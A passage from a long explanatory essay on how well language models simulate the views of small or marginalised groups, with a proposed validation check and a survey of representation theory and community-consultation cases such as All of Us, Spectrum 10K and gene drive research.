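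where *P* is the human result, *Q* is the prediction and *U* gives every option an equal share. A score of 0 is no better than assuming equal shares. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

Five leading models scored an average of 1.3 to 4.6 points lower when predicting a specific group's answers than when predicting the whole population's. The drop was largest for groups defined by religious practice, at 9.9 points, compared with only 1.2 for gender. These drops probably overstate the usual difficulty, because Hu and colleagues picked the questions on which groups differed most. However, they tested only one trait at a time, because the surveys had too few people to give reliable figures for combinations such as older women in the hills.

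Those scores are from 2025, and larger models did better, so today's best models would probably score higher. But *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that OpenAI's smaller models averaged 60.3 points and its larger ones 56.5, and that newer models scored only modestly higher. Giving models more time to reason did not reliably help in that study, in SimBench or in the video experiment.

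Training a model specifically for this task may help more. In *MIMESIS* (2026), a small model trained to imitate chatbot users matched human behaviour in 94.0 per cent of comparisons, against 80.6 per cent for Claude Opus 5, a much more general model. The comparisons covered features such as pacing and conversational style. The result supports the view that these failures depend on how developers train a model, though imitating how people use a chatbot is very different from knowing what a minority thinks.

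The evidence on poorly documented populations is less encouraging. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) compared simulated people from Bangladesh with real responses and found that every model performed much worse than the human respondents.

A model can also portray a group badly when the prompt doesn't mention that group. *The Personality Trap* (2026) asked models to invent people from personality test results. When the results indicated extreme psychoticism, a trait associated with hostility and coldness, several models made far too many of the people LGBTQ+ or non-binary. The language developer should therefore ask for stories about a thief, a doctor and a drunk, and count how often each one speaks the minority language.

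### Asking for a group's average

A model may describe a group's views more accurately if it doesn't have to play a member of the group. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic. The correct answers came from group members' own ratings of the comment. Other people also guessed the percentages, so the researchers could compare their estimates with the models'.

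They split the error of an average of *k* guesses into three parts:

*average squared error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k*.

Bias is how far the guesses are off on average. *V* is the variance, or how widely the guesses scatter around their average, and *γ* (gamma) is the correlation between different guessers' errors. Adding guessers reduces only the last term, so it won't remove a misconception they all share.

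Suppose people's guesses are 10 percentage points too low on average, with a variance of 0.04 and a correlation of 0.25. One guess has an average squared error of 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.05, or a typical miss of 22 points. Averaging ten guesses reduces the typical miss to 15 points, but averaging more can't bring it below 14. A model that is 12 points too high on average, with a variance of only 0.001, has a typical miss of about 12 points. The model is therefore more accurate than the average of any number of guesses, despite its larger bias.

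Amin and colleagues found that a single estimate from a model was more accurate than a single person's guess, even when that person belonged to the group. For women's judgments, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of 3 to 5 women's ratings.

That is useful when the alternative is asking nobody, but it is a low standard. If women are evenly split over a comment, the share in a random sample of four typically differs from the true share by √(0.25/4) = 0.25, or 25 percentage points. With a sample of 100, the difference is typically 5 points.

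*Synthetic social data* (Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo, 2025) compared simulated data from six models with the World Values Survey on 15 questions about economic views and well-being in Argentina, Britain, China and the United States. The average of two randomly chosen respondents was closer to the true average than the simulated data was in 60.8 per cent of cases. This rose to over 86 per cent with 16 respondents and 97.6 per cent with 128.

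Part of the difference may come from the prompts. Ivetta and colleagues told each model to answer as a person of a certain age, class and country, whereas Amin and colleagues defined toxicity and asked directly for a percentage. Amin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models are better at describing a range of opinions than at reproducing it by role-playing. If the health office asks a model at all, it should therefore ask "What share of speakers would prefer home visits?" But by either estimate, interviewing a few dozen randomly chosen speakers would probably serve it better.

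The advantage Amin and colleagues found also weakens for the groups that are hardest to survey. On a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot replies, all 16 models they tested made larger errors as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. Errors were also generally larger for less common groups. But narrowing the group didn't always increase errors, since several models predicted young men with little education better than young people as a whole.

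Another of their tests measured how well an estimator could predict which comments would divide two groups. Between men and non-binary people, the correlation between predicted and actual differences was 0.31 for human guessers from those groups and 0.05 to 0.08 for three models with reasoning switched on. Only GPT-5.1 with less reasoning came close to the human result. The actual figures for non-binary people are uncertain because they rest on about 15 ratings per comment.

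Reasoning sometimes made predictions clearly worse. One comment contained the words "MEN ARE TRASH", and a Qwen model reasoned that non-binary people would mind less because they were not the target. It predicted that 42 per cent of them would call the comment toxic, but 89 per cent did. Amin and colleagues call this "criterion drift", because the model had stopped estimating how people would react and started applying a definition. A community of 10,000 is likely to be scarcer in training data than any group in their study, so the language developer should expect models to do badly on it.

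### Why both findings can be right

Amin and colleagues judge a model by its estimate of an average, while Wang and colleagues compare individual answers. A model can estimate the average perfectly and still get the individual answers wrong. Suppose speakers rate a plan to close the village clinic from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour), and half choose 1 and half choose 5. A model that answers 3 every time has the average exactly right, but no speaker gave that answer.

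SimBench's formula would penalize this model heavily. The prediction and the human result do not overlap, so the distance between them is 1. A prediction of equal shares for all five options would be only 0.6 away from the human result, so the model's score is 100 × (1 − 1/0.6), or about −67. An official who saw only the average might conclude that the village was indifferent, when everyone had strong feelings about the clinic.

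Even if a better model predicted the 50–50 split exactly, the office would know only how many people object. It wouldn't have their agreement. A speaker can refuse, bargain for a bus to the next clinic, or change her mind after hearing a neighbour, and a forecast of her answer can't do any of this for her. Amin and colleagues accept that in high-stakes decisions, people's right to take part may outweigh statistical accuracy.

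### Conditions for using simulations in policy

Accuracy can even make a simulation more dangerous. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, imagine a model of how immigrants in a country behave. A government could use it to design better housing and health services, or to find the most effective way to deport people. They propose three preconditions for letting simulations inform policy:

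- **Do not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral.** Developers should check the results against what the community reports as well as historical records, which may reflect past discrimination. They should gather calibration data with the community and disclose which differences within it the model cannot capture. If they cannot do this, policymakers should not apply the simulation to that group, and the official record should make that clear.
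- **Do not simulate people without their participation.** The people concerned should help choose the scenarios, outcomes and assumptions before anyone builds the model. Afterwards they should get the results in plain language and have a formal chance to dispute how officials interpret them.
- **Do not simulate without accountability.** The record should name whoever commissioned the simulation, chose its scenarios and validated it. The commissioning body should not control the validation, and people affected need a way to challenge the result.

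Nobody has yet shown how well these proposals work. Luo and colleagues seem too strict in one respect: they would count any divergence between a simulation and a community's reports as a failure of the model, but people sometimes misdescribe their own behaviour. If speakers say they keep nearly all their clinic appointments and the records show that they miss a third, the developer should ask them why before deciding which source is wrong, because the records may include appointments people missed when their bus never came.

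Meeting the preconditions would also use up most of the time and money that simulation is supposed to save. A developer that has gathered speakers to design and check a simulation could simply ask them about the nurse. Simulation makes more sense for questions that are hard to answer by asking people, such as how a crowd would leave a burning stadium.

Using a model to suggest questions is less risky than using it to supply answers. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) used simulated developers, users, regulators and others to list the risks of a companion chatbot. They then divided 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries into 11 teams. Teams that started from the simulated list identified more risks, especially wider social risks, than teams that started from a list by AI practitioners. No team started without a list, so the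 experiment can't show whether people do better with one. Still, a silly suggestion wastes only a minute of such a meeting, because real people decide what to do with it. The language developer could bring speakers 50 possible objections from the model, ideally after the speakers have listed their own.

### A check the developer can run

Before testing, the developer should decide what the simulated answers will be used for. If anyone will treat them as the speakers' agreement, no score can justify using them, and the developer has to ask the speakers. If the answers will be used only as a forecast or a description, the developer can run the following check.

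The sample should contain 200 randomly chosen speakers, 100 from the coast and 100 from the hills. It should leave out the 300 contributors, because the model learned from their data and might repeat it. Another 100 people who do not speak the language should answer as they imagine a speaker would. Everyone gets the same ten questions, some of them divisive, and interviewers should record the answers of speakers who don't write. The model then answers each question 100 times as a coastal speaker and 100 times as a hill speaker, and separately estimates the share of each group that would choose each option.

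The numbers of people and simulated answers should match within each comparison. The nearest answer in a large sample tends to be closer than the nearest in a small one, so comparing 200 speakers with 100 outsiders would make the model look more like the speakers than it is.

| What to compare | How to calculate it | What rules out simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The model's estimate of the share choosing an option, minus the real share, in each region | A miss of more than 10 points in either region |
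| Spread | The SimBench score for the shares of all options | A score of 0 or less on a divisive question |
| Flattening | Average distance between pairs of the model's answers, divided by the same figure for speakers | A ratio clearly below 1 |
| Misportrayal | Average distance to the nearest speaker, minus average distance to the nearest outsider | A result clearly above 0 |
| Use of the profile | Agreement with coastal speakers before and after changing "coastal" to "hill" in the prompt | No drop, on questions where the regions differ |

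"Clearly" here means that the 95 per cent margin of error excludes the value in the table. For a sample of 100, that margin is about 10 points, the same as the limit, so this check cannot reliably detect smaller misses. A wrong answer about closing a clinic matters more than one about opening hours, so the developer would need more speakers and a stricter limit for it. The developer should agree on the limits with speakers before seeing any results. The misportrayal test works only on questions where speakers and outsiders answer differently.

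Each use needs its own checks. For a forecast of how many people would use a service, the average matters most. If the answers are presented as showing what speakers are like, a model that fails the check for either flattening or misportrayal should not be used to simulate them.

Suppose one question is whether clinics should open in the evening. On the coast, 70 per cent of people want this, and in the hills, 30 per cent do. The two regions have equal populations. The model estimates 50 per cent for both, so its overall figure is correct, but it fails the check because it is off by 20 points in each region. An office that relied on the overall figure might open every clinic two evenings a week, which would suit neither region.

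Journalists and officials already ask the public version of the model what "the community" thinks, so a failure matters there too. The developer should stop the model from answering as "we" and have it cite dated statements by named speakers or organisations.

A pass covers only that version of the model and questions much like the ones tested. Hullman and colleagues warn that a close match in one setting cannot rule out bias in another. They cite a study of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects found in people, but also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that people had not significantly shown. They prefer statistical calibration, which uses real answers to correct the simulated ones. In its simplest form,

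*estimate = model's average prediction for all speakers + average of (real answer − prediction) among the speakers asked*.

If the model predicts 50 per cent support and a random sample of speakers is 12 points more favourable than it predicted for them, the corrected estimate is 62 per cent. The correction removes the model's bias on average, but it requires a new sample of speakers for each question. It also makes the estimate more precise only if the model can predict differences between speakers. If its prediction is the same for everyone, the formula returns the average answer of the people sampled.

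To run this check, the developer will need to interview 200 speakers, the same number it had hoped to avoid interviewing. In the same interviews, it can ask them whether they would prefer the nurse or the home visits.

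## Deciding who may speak for a group

The language developer could learn what people prefer by interviewing 200 speakers, but to negotiate over spelling or ask for new recordings, it would need someone to answer on the speakers' behalf. Suppose three people offer, each claiming to speak for the group. The chair of the language council, a retired teacher, wants the council's standard spelling used everywhere. A 24-year-old who makes popular videos in the language wants a keyboard that accepts the way her friends write. The head of an emigrants' association wants children abroad to learn to spell without a machine's help.

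### Authority from the group

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that theories about elected and appointed officials tend to emphasise authorisation and accountability. The people represented give someone the role through a recognised procedure and can later make her answer for what she did in it. If adults in the villages elect the language council every four years, its chair has a much better claim to speak for them than the other two.

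Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the classic modern work on the subject, treats such procedures as insufficient because a political representative has to act, unlike a map, which can stand for a country without doing anything. Saward's *The Representative Claim* (2006) quotes Pitkin's definition of representing as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". An elected chair who never asked anyone about keyboards would not meet that definition.

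Saward objects that Pitkin takes for granted that the represented are a known group with known interests. Someone has to decide whether the "speakers" of a language include an emigrant's daughter who understands it but answers in another. A town can settle such questions with an electoral roll, but there is no roll of people who pronounce a vowel the same way. Even a valid election gives authority only over certain matters. Villagers who elect a council to approve schoolbooks have not authorized it to decide about health data, just as the Havasupai council's approval of diabetes research did not cover research on schizophrenia.

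### Shared experience

Nobody elected the video maker, but she types in the language all day and the chair does not. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, considers when that sort of likeness should count. A "descriptive" representative shares the group's typical experiences or visible traits, as a farmer does who represents a farming district. Disadvantaged groups gain from such representatives in four situations:

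- Members distrust the people who usually speak to them or for them.
- Their interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that nobody has yet worked out what they want on the issue.
- Others have long treated the group as unfit to govern.
- Past discrimination has left members doubting that the political system is legitimate.

Interests in AI are often uncrystallized, meaning that people have not yet worked out what they want. No candidate for the council has campaigned on whether software should be allowed to guess a person's illness from how they pronounce a vowel, so the last election is a poor guide to what voters think about it. Someone who has lived with a problem is more likely to notice what matters when a new question comes up.

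Mansbridge also distinguishes discussing a decision from voting on it. A meeting about the design of surgical instruments needs to hear from left-handers, and in theory one is enough. In a vote on conflicting interests, each group's voting power should be proportional to its size, but a right-handed representative who fears losing left-handers' support can vote on their behalf perfectly well.

Disadvantaged groups often need several representatives even for discussion. The representatives can develop an unpopular idea together, find the courage to voice it, and sit on more than one committee. They can also disagree with each other. If 20 per cent of emigrants oppose their association's position, one emigrant picked at random has a 20 per cent chance of opposing it. If five are picked, the chance that at least one opposes it is *1 − 0.8⁵*, or about 67 per cent.

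The strongest evidence against relying on likeness is that representatives who share a group's trait may not act for that group. Mansbridge cites a study of New Hampshire, then the US state with the highest share of women legislators, which found that most of these women did not see themselves as acting for women. Likeness can also make voters less watchful, and it encourages "essentialism", the assumption that all members of a group share one nature. Mansbridge accepts these drawbacks and concludes that relying on likeness is justified only where a group's history makes shared experience especially useful. So the video maker's age is a reason to ask her about typing, but it does not give her special authority to say what all young speakers want.

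### Claims and audiences

Saward's theory treats representation as a claim that people make and others can reject. A *maker* presents an *audience* with a *subject* that stands for an *object*, meaning a picture of the group. The *referent* is the actual people the picture is about. When the head of the association tells the developer that emigrants are "families losing their language", she is both maker and subject, the developer is the audience, and her description is the object. The referent is the emigrants themselves, including those who are happy to lose the language.

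The scheme also fits the language model. The developer is the maker, the model is the subject, and the "we" in its answers is the object. The referent is 10,000 people, and the audience is whichever journalist or official asked the question. The model can serve as a representative without being elected if officials act on its answers.

People can "read back" a claim to speak for them by asking "who are you to tell me what I want?" Such a claim may silence them by taking their place, but it can also provoke them to organise. Coastal speakers, for example, might form their own group for the first time after hearing the model speak for them.

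*Representation as claims-making* (2010) objects that this emphasis on performance risks overlooking responsiveness, which Pitkin treated as central. An official may accept the model's account of village opinion without any villager hearing of it, which leaves the villagers no chance to dispute it. In a later article, Saward recommends asking above all what the people spoken for think of the claim, and whether they have a chance to make counter-claims.

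The philosopher Wendy Salkin gives audiences an even larger role. In *Speaking for Others*, Salkin (2024) defines an informal representative as someone whom an audience treats as speaking for others on public matters, although that person was not chosen through a formal procedure. In 1895 Booker T. Washington told a mixed audience in Atlanta that agitating for social equality was "the extremest folly", and pledged Black Southerners' help to white Southerners. Black Americans had not elected Washington, but a former governor of Georgia introduced him as their representative, and two presidents later sought his advice. The writer W. E. B. Du Bois complained that white Southerners were only too willing to grant Black Americans so little if their spokesman asked for no more.

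Audiences can also give the role of representative to people who don't want it or don't know they have it. Salkin (2021) calls this conscription in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*. Townsend and Lupin (2021), in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, describe consultations in Uganda about a programme to reduce emissions from forests. NGOs divided local people into "communities" such as bricklayers and charcoal dealers, then invited "representatives" who had no mandate from the others. In Australia, an Aboriginal civil servant told an interviewer that colleagues treated his opinions as an Indigenous perspective, even though he repeatedly told them to go and ask Aboriginal people.

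Townsend and Lupin distinguish speaking *as* a member, which offers a perspective, from speaking *for* a group, which can commit the group. Any of the 300 contributors could speak as a member. If the developer recorded a contributor's opinion as the community's approval, it would misrepresent both her and the community.

### The costs of speaking and of staying silent

These cases might suggest that nobody should speak for others without a mandate. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) asks whether it is ever valid to speak for others, particularly people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. Salkin (2021), citing Alcoff in *Democracy within, justice without*, notes the danger that a speaker may draw attention to herself instead of the group. The musician Bono has faced the related complaint that he took up political space that Africans might have used to speak about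 Africa.

Refusing to speak for a group can leave its members with no advocate. Few elected politicians in the United States, for example, will question the rules on where registered sex offenders may live, because doing so could end their careers. In *Speaking for Others*, Salkin therefore allows outsiders to represent a group when its members are shut out of the meeting, when the audience is unlikely to believe them, when the work would burden them too heavily, when speaking could expose them to serious harm, or when they ask an outsider to do it. A patient with the stigmatised condition cannot easily protest against the model's guesses about health without revealing her diagnosis, but her doctor could protest for her.

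Salkin argues that anyone who informally represents an oppressed or marginalised group has two sets of duties. "Justice without" duties require her to use her position against the injustice the group faces. "Democracy within" duties concern how she treats its members. She should consult them, tell them what she is doing, welcome criticism and train people who could replace her, even if they become rivals. During the Montgomery bus boycott, for example, Martin Luther King negotiated with the city and the bus company behind closed doors, and the boycotters might never have known if he had not published the details. When the two sets conflict, the democracy within duties take priority unless there is a special justification.

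A representative the group has not authorised may influence an audience, but Salkin holds that she has no power to make concessions on the group's behalf. The developer can learn a lot from the video maker, but it cannot treat her agreement as the speakers' permission.

The main weakness of this account is that nobody can reliably enforce the duties; a vain spokesperson, for example, will not train her rivals. Salkin partly answers this by giving audiences duties as well. Before treating someone as a spokesperson, an audience should have reason to think she knows enough, is willing, and has or would have the group's authorisation. If there is a standing presumption against treating her as a spokesperson, the audience must also have rebutted it. Salkin admits that these conditions are hard to meet. The developer is well placed to apply them because it can decline to deal with someone, but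 it also has a motive to pick whoever is most agreeable. If it published its reasons, speakers could challenge the choice.

### Questions for a proposed spokesperson

The theories suggest five questions that a developer can put to anyone who offers to speak for a group:

1. **Who chose you, and for what?** An election by members counts for more than an invitation from the developer, and only for the matters the election covered.
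2. **Who can remove you?** If only the developer can, by ending a contract, the spokesperson answers to the developer.
3. **Whom do you leave out?** The developer should compare the answer with its own list of affected groups.
4. **What do you gain?** Payment for time is reasonable. Payment that depends on approving the model is a bribe, and status or a future job can have a similar effect.
5. **What happens when members disagree with you?** A good answer describes a real disagreement and what came of it.

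Someone the group did not choose can still give a developer information or advice. To give permission on the group's behalf, she needs authority from the group for that decision, and members need some way to withdraw that authority.

### All of Us and the tribal nations

The All of Us Research Program, run by the US National Institutes of Health, aims to collect health data and DNA from at least a million people. American Indians and Alaska Natives could enrol as individuals, including those who lived in cities, away from tribal land. Tribal nations said they should have a say in the research, because studying a few members can produce findings about the whole tribe.

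NIH consulted the nations. In 2021 it said it was withholding from researchers all data from participants who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. It would not release the data until those participants had time to learn the results of the consultation and decide whether to stay in the programme. The nations could therefore give their views before any release, but each participant still decided what happened to their own data.

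An elected tribal government does well on the questions about choice and removal. It also has a claim to represent its citizens that does not depend on resembling them. *"A Contingent 'Yes'" Revisited* (Mansbridge, 2023) accepts that where a treaty gives a people a right to representation, and does not violate human rights, the treaty should prevail. Given such a treaty and a history of deep injustice, Mansbridge considers her four situations "close to irrelevant". All of Us also seeks advice from panels of participants, who can speak about the experience of taking part but have no authority to waive a nation's rights.

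It is harder to say who is left out when a tribal government speaks for the group. People can identify as American Indian without being citizens of any nation, and a citizen in Chicago may want researchers to use her data even if her government does not. A tribal veto over all her data would override her choice. But if she stays in the programme, researchers can still learn something about relatives who never joined, and NIH's arrangement gives those relatives little protection.

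One way to divide the decision is to require a nation's permission for any study that names it or draws conclusions about it. Individual consent could then be enough for studies that pool many people's data without recording their nation. Researchers would have to check that other details, such as a rare place of residence, could not link the findings to a particular nation.

### Spectrum 10K

Autistic people have no government that could claim a say in this way. Spectrum 10K, a British study, planned to collect DNA from thousands of them. After protests in 2021, the investigators paused it and hired a firm, Hopkins Van Mil, to consult the autistic community. The firm was also to assemble a group that would help redesign the study's protocol and participant materials.

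Leneh Buckle, an autistic researcher, agreed to co-lead the consultation as a freelancer, knowing that some people criticised any autistic person willing to associate with a genetic study. The consultation report was due in autumn 2023 but had not appeared by 30 October 2024.

Buckle could not have given permission for autistic people in general, because no electorate existed that could have appointed or removed Buckle. But helping to run a consultation is different from approving a study, and critics who treat the two as the same may be assigning the consultant a role that nobody offered. Their worry is still reasonable, because investigators can point to an autistic colleague as evidence of support, whatever that colleague thinks. Townsend and Lupin quote an Aboriginal civil servant who suspected his department of wanting to "sound like we consulted".

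When opponents of a study boycott its consultation, the study looks more popular than it is. Suppose organisers invite 100 autistic people to a meeting, of whom 60 oppose the study and 40 support it. If 40 of the opponents stay away and everyone else attends, the meeting will have 20 opponents and 40 supporters. Support will be 67 per cent in the room, compared with 40 per cent among those invited. Organisers should therefore report how many people refused and, if they are willing to explain, why.

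The number of community members who attend also matters. The working group of another autism genetics project, the Autism Genetics Outcomes initiative, had 28 members, two of whom were autistic. Two people can supply facts that the others lack, but they can hardly show how much autistic people disagree about genetic research.

### When nobody can opt out

An individual could leave All of Us or decline to join Spectrum 10K, but a villager cannot opt out of a local release of gene drive mosquitoes. Gene drives are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population, and researchers hope to use them in mosquitoes to reduce malaria. *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* (Thizy, Pare Toe and colleagues, 2021) reports on five weeks of online discussion about how African communities could agree to a release. The research project Target Malaria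 organised the workshop with the Kenya Medical Research Institute and the Pan African Mosquito Control Association.

The organisers' questions on representation and legitimacy apply to the language model with little change:

- How do researchers define the community, who belongs to it, and who judges?
- What would show that representatives truly reflect its interests and make-up, and what should a project do if they don't?
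- How can a project respect a community's usual way of deciding when that way neglects vulnerable members?
- How should it treat members who oppose the research, especially if most of the community disagrees with them?
- What does it owe to outsiders, such as distant campaign groups, who feel they have a stake?

The participants agreed that people in the affected communities must help define the community's boundaries and choose its representatives. Researchers should work with recognised authorities, such as elders and elected representatives, but also seek out people whose concerns those authorities may neglect, including women, ethnic minorities and disabled people. Communities near a release site might need a different form of agreement from those in the surrounding area, where local authorities could pass information back and forth.

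People who oppose a decision need a way to speak before and after it is made. The workshop recommended settling the procedure with the community in advance, so that people who dislike the outcome may at least accept how it was reached. The community should also be able to change or end the agreement later.

Thizy and colleagues define community agreement as permission on negotiated conditions, "with all relevant stakeholders having provided informed approval". Taken literally, this would give every stakeholder a veto, which is hard to reconcile with the advice on opponents. The workshop also did not resolve what to do when a trial covers several communities that disagree. Its participants came from the organisers' professional networks, so the recommendations reflect what researchers and engagement specialists think is fair, and villagers might want something stricter.

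Ending an agreement also has limited effect once a gene drive has spread. The language developer faces a milder version of this problem, because it can withdraw a model from its own servers but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

### Leaders and dissenters

Giving a group a voice can strengthen the people who already dominate it. The founders of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, a leading US civil rights organisation, concentrated on voting and dignified treatment in public places. Salkin quotes a historian who criticised this focus as remote from the lives of sharecroppers who could barely afford a bus fare. Washington's critics accused him of trying to control newspapers and suppress dissent. If the developer recognises the language council as the speakers' representative, a hill family that resents the council's spelling may find it harder to be heard.

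There are three main replies to this worry, each of which covers only some cases.

**Exit** lets a dissenter leave the group or refuse to take part. A speaker can withhold her recordings even if the council has approved the project. But exit has the same limits as individual consent. Insurers can still judge her by her accent, and she may lose the only keyboard in her language if she leaves.

**Internal votes** let members overrule their leaders. A vote needs a list of members, so it suits a union or a council better than a scattered population. It can also produce a result that depends on who runs it. Suppose the 7,000 adult speakers divide into three groups with these preferences about the keyboard:

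| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2,000 elders** | Standard spelling | No suggestions | Regional spellings |
| **3,000 young speakers** | Regional spellings | Standard spelling | No suggestions |
| **2,000 emigrants** | No suggestions | Regional spellings | Standard spelling |

Standard spelling beats no suggestions by 5,000 votes to 2,000, and no suggestions beats regional spellings by 4,000 to 3,000. But regional spellings beat standard spelling by 5,000 to 2,000, so each option loses to one of the others. This is called the Condorcet paradox. The chair, who favours standard spelling, can make it win by first holding a vote between regional spellings and no suggestions, then putting the winner against standard spelling. A different order would give a different winner, which is a good reason to agree on the voting rule before anyone knows how people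 will vote.

**Recorded dissent** means publishing the objections beside the decision, with the number of people who held them. The result stands, but the developer can't present a narrow majority as "the community", and the minority has something to cite when the agreement comes up for renewal. In a small community, names could expose objectors to their neighbours, so the record may have to give only reasons and numbers. Silence is weak evidence of support because, as Salkin notes, it is hard to distinguish members of an oppressed group who agree from those whom oppression has silenced.

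A further safeguard is to recognise more than one spokesperson. Unlike a parliament, which has a fixed number of seats, a group can have as many informal representatives as audiences will listen to. Salkin thinks competition among them can bring out the group's different views and make it less dependent on any one leader. This is also a reason not to make every informal role official. However, a developer that hears from several representatives can choose the one it prefers.

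Mansbridge warns that vetoes favour the status quo in unequal ways, even though a veto would seem to protect the group best. If the council can block any change to the keyboard, young speakers will have to keep using whatever spelling was there first.

### Elders, young speakers and emigrants

The five questions give different answers for the three people who want to speak to the developer:

| | Council chair | Video maker | Head of emigrants' association |
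|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chose them?** | Adults in the villages, to settle spelling and approve schoolbooks | Nobody; viewers follow her | 400 paying members |
| **Who can remove them?** | Voters, every four years | Nobody, though viewers can leave | Members, at the annual meeting |
| **Whom do they leave out?** | Emigrants | People who don't watch her videos | The other 1,600 adult emigrants |
| **What do they gain?** | More authority for the council | A larger audience, perhaps paid work as a tester | More pupils for the association's language classes |
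| **What happens when members disagree?** | The council votes and publishes the count | She argues with them in the comments | Members vote, but non-members have no say |

None of them can speak for all the speakers on every subject, so the developer should split up the decisions. Most of the argument about spelling doesn't need a common decision, because the keyboard can let each user choose standard spelling, regional spellings or no suggestions. Schools still need a default, because many pupils will never change it. The council has a mandate to set it, provided it hears from the hill and coastal teachers first. The video maker's advice is most useful on how to make the settings easy to find.

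Health guesses are different because a speaker has no setting to opt out of what an insurer infers from her voice. Suppose the council wants the health data removed, but the head of the association wants it kept because some emigrants hope for early warnings of illness. Neither has a mandate to decide about health data. The developer should leave the data out unless a wider vote of speakers approves a specific use, since it can add the data later but cannot make insurers forget what they have learned. Because this would leave some emigrants without the warnings they hoped for, the developer should set a date to reconsider.

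Even a unanimous vote of the speakers would not cover the 500 people in the next valley who share the shortened vowel. They have no spokesperson, for the reason Juengst gave. A doctor or consumer organisation could argue their case but not give permission for them.

The model has no authority from any group either, which is another reason to cite named sources instead of answering as "we". If an official asks what the community thinks about spelling, the model could give the council's position, with the date and vote count, then the association's position and the number of members behind it. It could also quote the video maker by name and include the objections the council recorded. The official would then know that the speakers disagree and whom to call.

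## Convening the people affected

Suppose the language developer now wants to use the questionnaires to build a feature that screens callers for illness. The council chair, the video maker and the head of the emigrants' association can each tell it something useful, but none of them can approve the feature. The developer could bring them and other speakers together with its engineers. The results of such a meeting depend heavily on choices the organiser makes beforehand.

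One of those choices is whether to hold a meeting at all. Hausman's *Protecting Groups from Genetic Research* (2008) argues that community engagement is justified for some kinds of harm but not others, and warns that it can itself do harm. Both points apply to the language case. Teachers know things about pupils' spelling that the developer does not, and they disagree about what they want, so a meeting could improve the decision. If a security flaw exposes the contributors' health answers, the developer should fix it the same day, because speakers have nothing to deliberate about. Inviting "people with the shortened vowel" to a meeting would do damage by advertising the link between their accent and a heart condition. The developer could instead put the same question to a mixed panel and ask nobody to attend as a carrier of the trait.

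### Three years of meetings

CHIRON (Community Health Interests for Researchers and Oversight Networks), a US health research project, shows in unusual detail what a long convening involves. The project aimed to create a toolkit to help researchers and ethics boards reduce group harm in studies that use biorepositories, which are shared stores of samples and health data (Kalweit, Marten and colleagues, *Cultivating Authentic Partnership*, 2026).

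The project brought in 29 community members, 25 as "community experts" on their own lives and four as facilitators. They formed four groups: Indigenous people, LGBTQ+ people, Black people, and people with genetic variants that carry a high risk of disease. Each group held seven 90-minute video meetings between June and September 2023. Members reviewed a trial version of the toolkit in 2024. Four teams of researchers and oversight staff then tested it, and members helped to analyse the teams' feedback.

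Kalweit and colleagues put the members' work at 1,026 hours over the three years. The hours they list for facilitators in each phase add up to 149 fewer than the facilitator total they give. The commitment was large whichever facilitator figure is right, whereas the method they adapted, the Community Engagement Studio, normally consults community members once per study.

### The question and the power to answer it

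The language developer could ask its panel "How should the app explain its health guesses?" or "Should the model guess at anyone's health?" The first question presupposes that the feature will exist, so a speaker who opposes it can influence only how it is explained. The developer should ask the broader question first and disclose what it has already decided and why.

Before any member joined CHIRON, its grant proposal had committed the project to nudge theory, which tries to change behaviour through the way choices are presented. The members wanted to teach researchers more directly, but the project kept the nudges. Kalweit and colleagues acknowledge that members did not have full control over the design. Funders usually want a plan before they pay for anyone to be consulted, so projects will often make some design decisions before members join. Organisers could ask for a small planning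 grant first and leave the form of the product open until members have met.

A panel can have three main kinds of power. It can advise, in which case the developer listens and then decides. It can share the decision, with speakers and staff settling the design together under a voting rule. Or it can hold a veto, in which case the developer designs the feature but the panel can stop its release.

Small details of a voting rule can matter more than its label. Suppose five speakers and five employees of the same organization decide by simple majority. If the employees vote together, they need only one speaker's vote to win 6–4. If the rule also requires a majority of the speakers, they need three.

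A developer can give an unelected panel a veto by promising in writing not to release the feature over the panel's objection. The panel's refusal then protects everyone, though its approval is still not the community's permission. A veto seems right for guesses about people's health, which are hard to undo, while advice is enough for the layout of a settings menu. The developer should state in the invitation which power it is offering, because some people will spend six evenings to make a decision but not to offer a suggestion.

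### Who is in the room

Drawing names at random stops the developer from picking its friends, but a small panel can easily miss a minority. If a minority makes up a share *p* of the community, the chance that a random panel of *n* people includes none of its members is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*.

A panel of 12 people chosen at random has a 28 per cent chance of including nobody from a minority that makes up 10 per cent of the community (0.9¹²). For a panel of 30, the chance is 4 per cent (0.9³⁰), but there is an 18 per cent chance of including one member of the minority or none, and a lone member has nobody to back her up. A panel of 30 also has an 89 per cent chance of including nobody from a group of 40 speakers who make up 0.4 per cent of the community.

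These figures apply if everyone invited accepts. If members of the 10 per cent minority accept half as often as other people, they make up only about 5 per cent of the volunteers. The chance that a panel of 30 includes none of them then rises from 4 to 20 per cent.

Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen residents study a policy question and make recommendations, use two lotteries to select their members. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisers typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random. From those who volunteer, they draw 30 to 200 whose mix of age, gender and other traits matches the population. The language has fewer speakers than the number of people typically invited, so the developer could skip the first lottery and write to every adult speaker.

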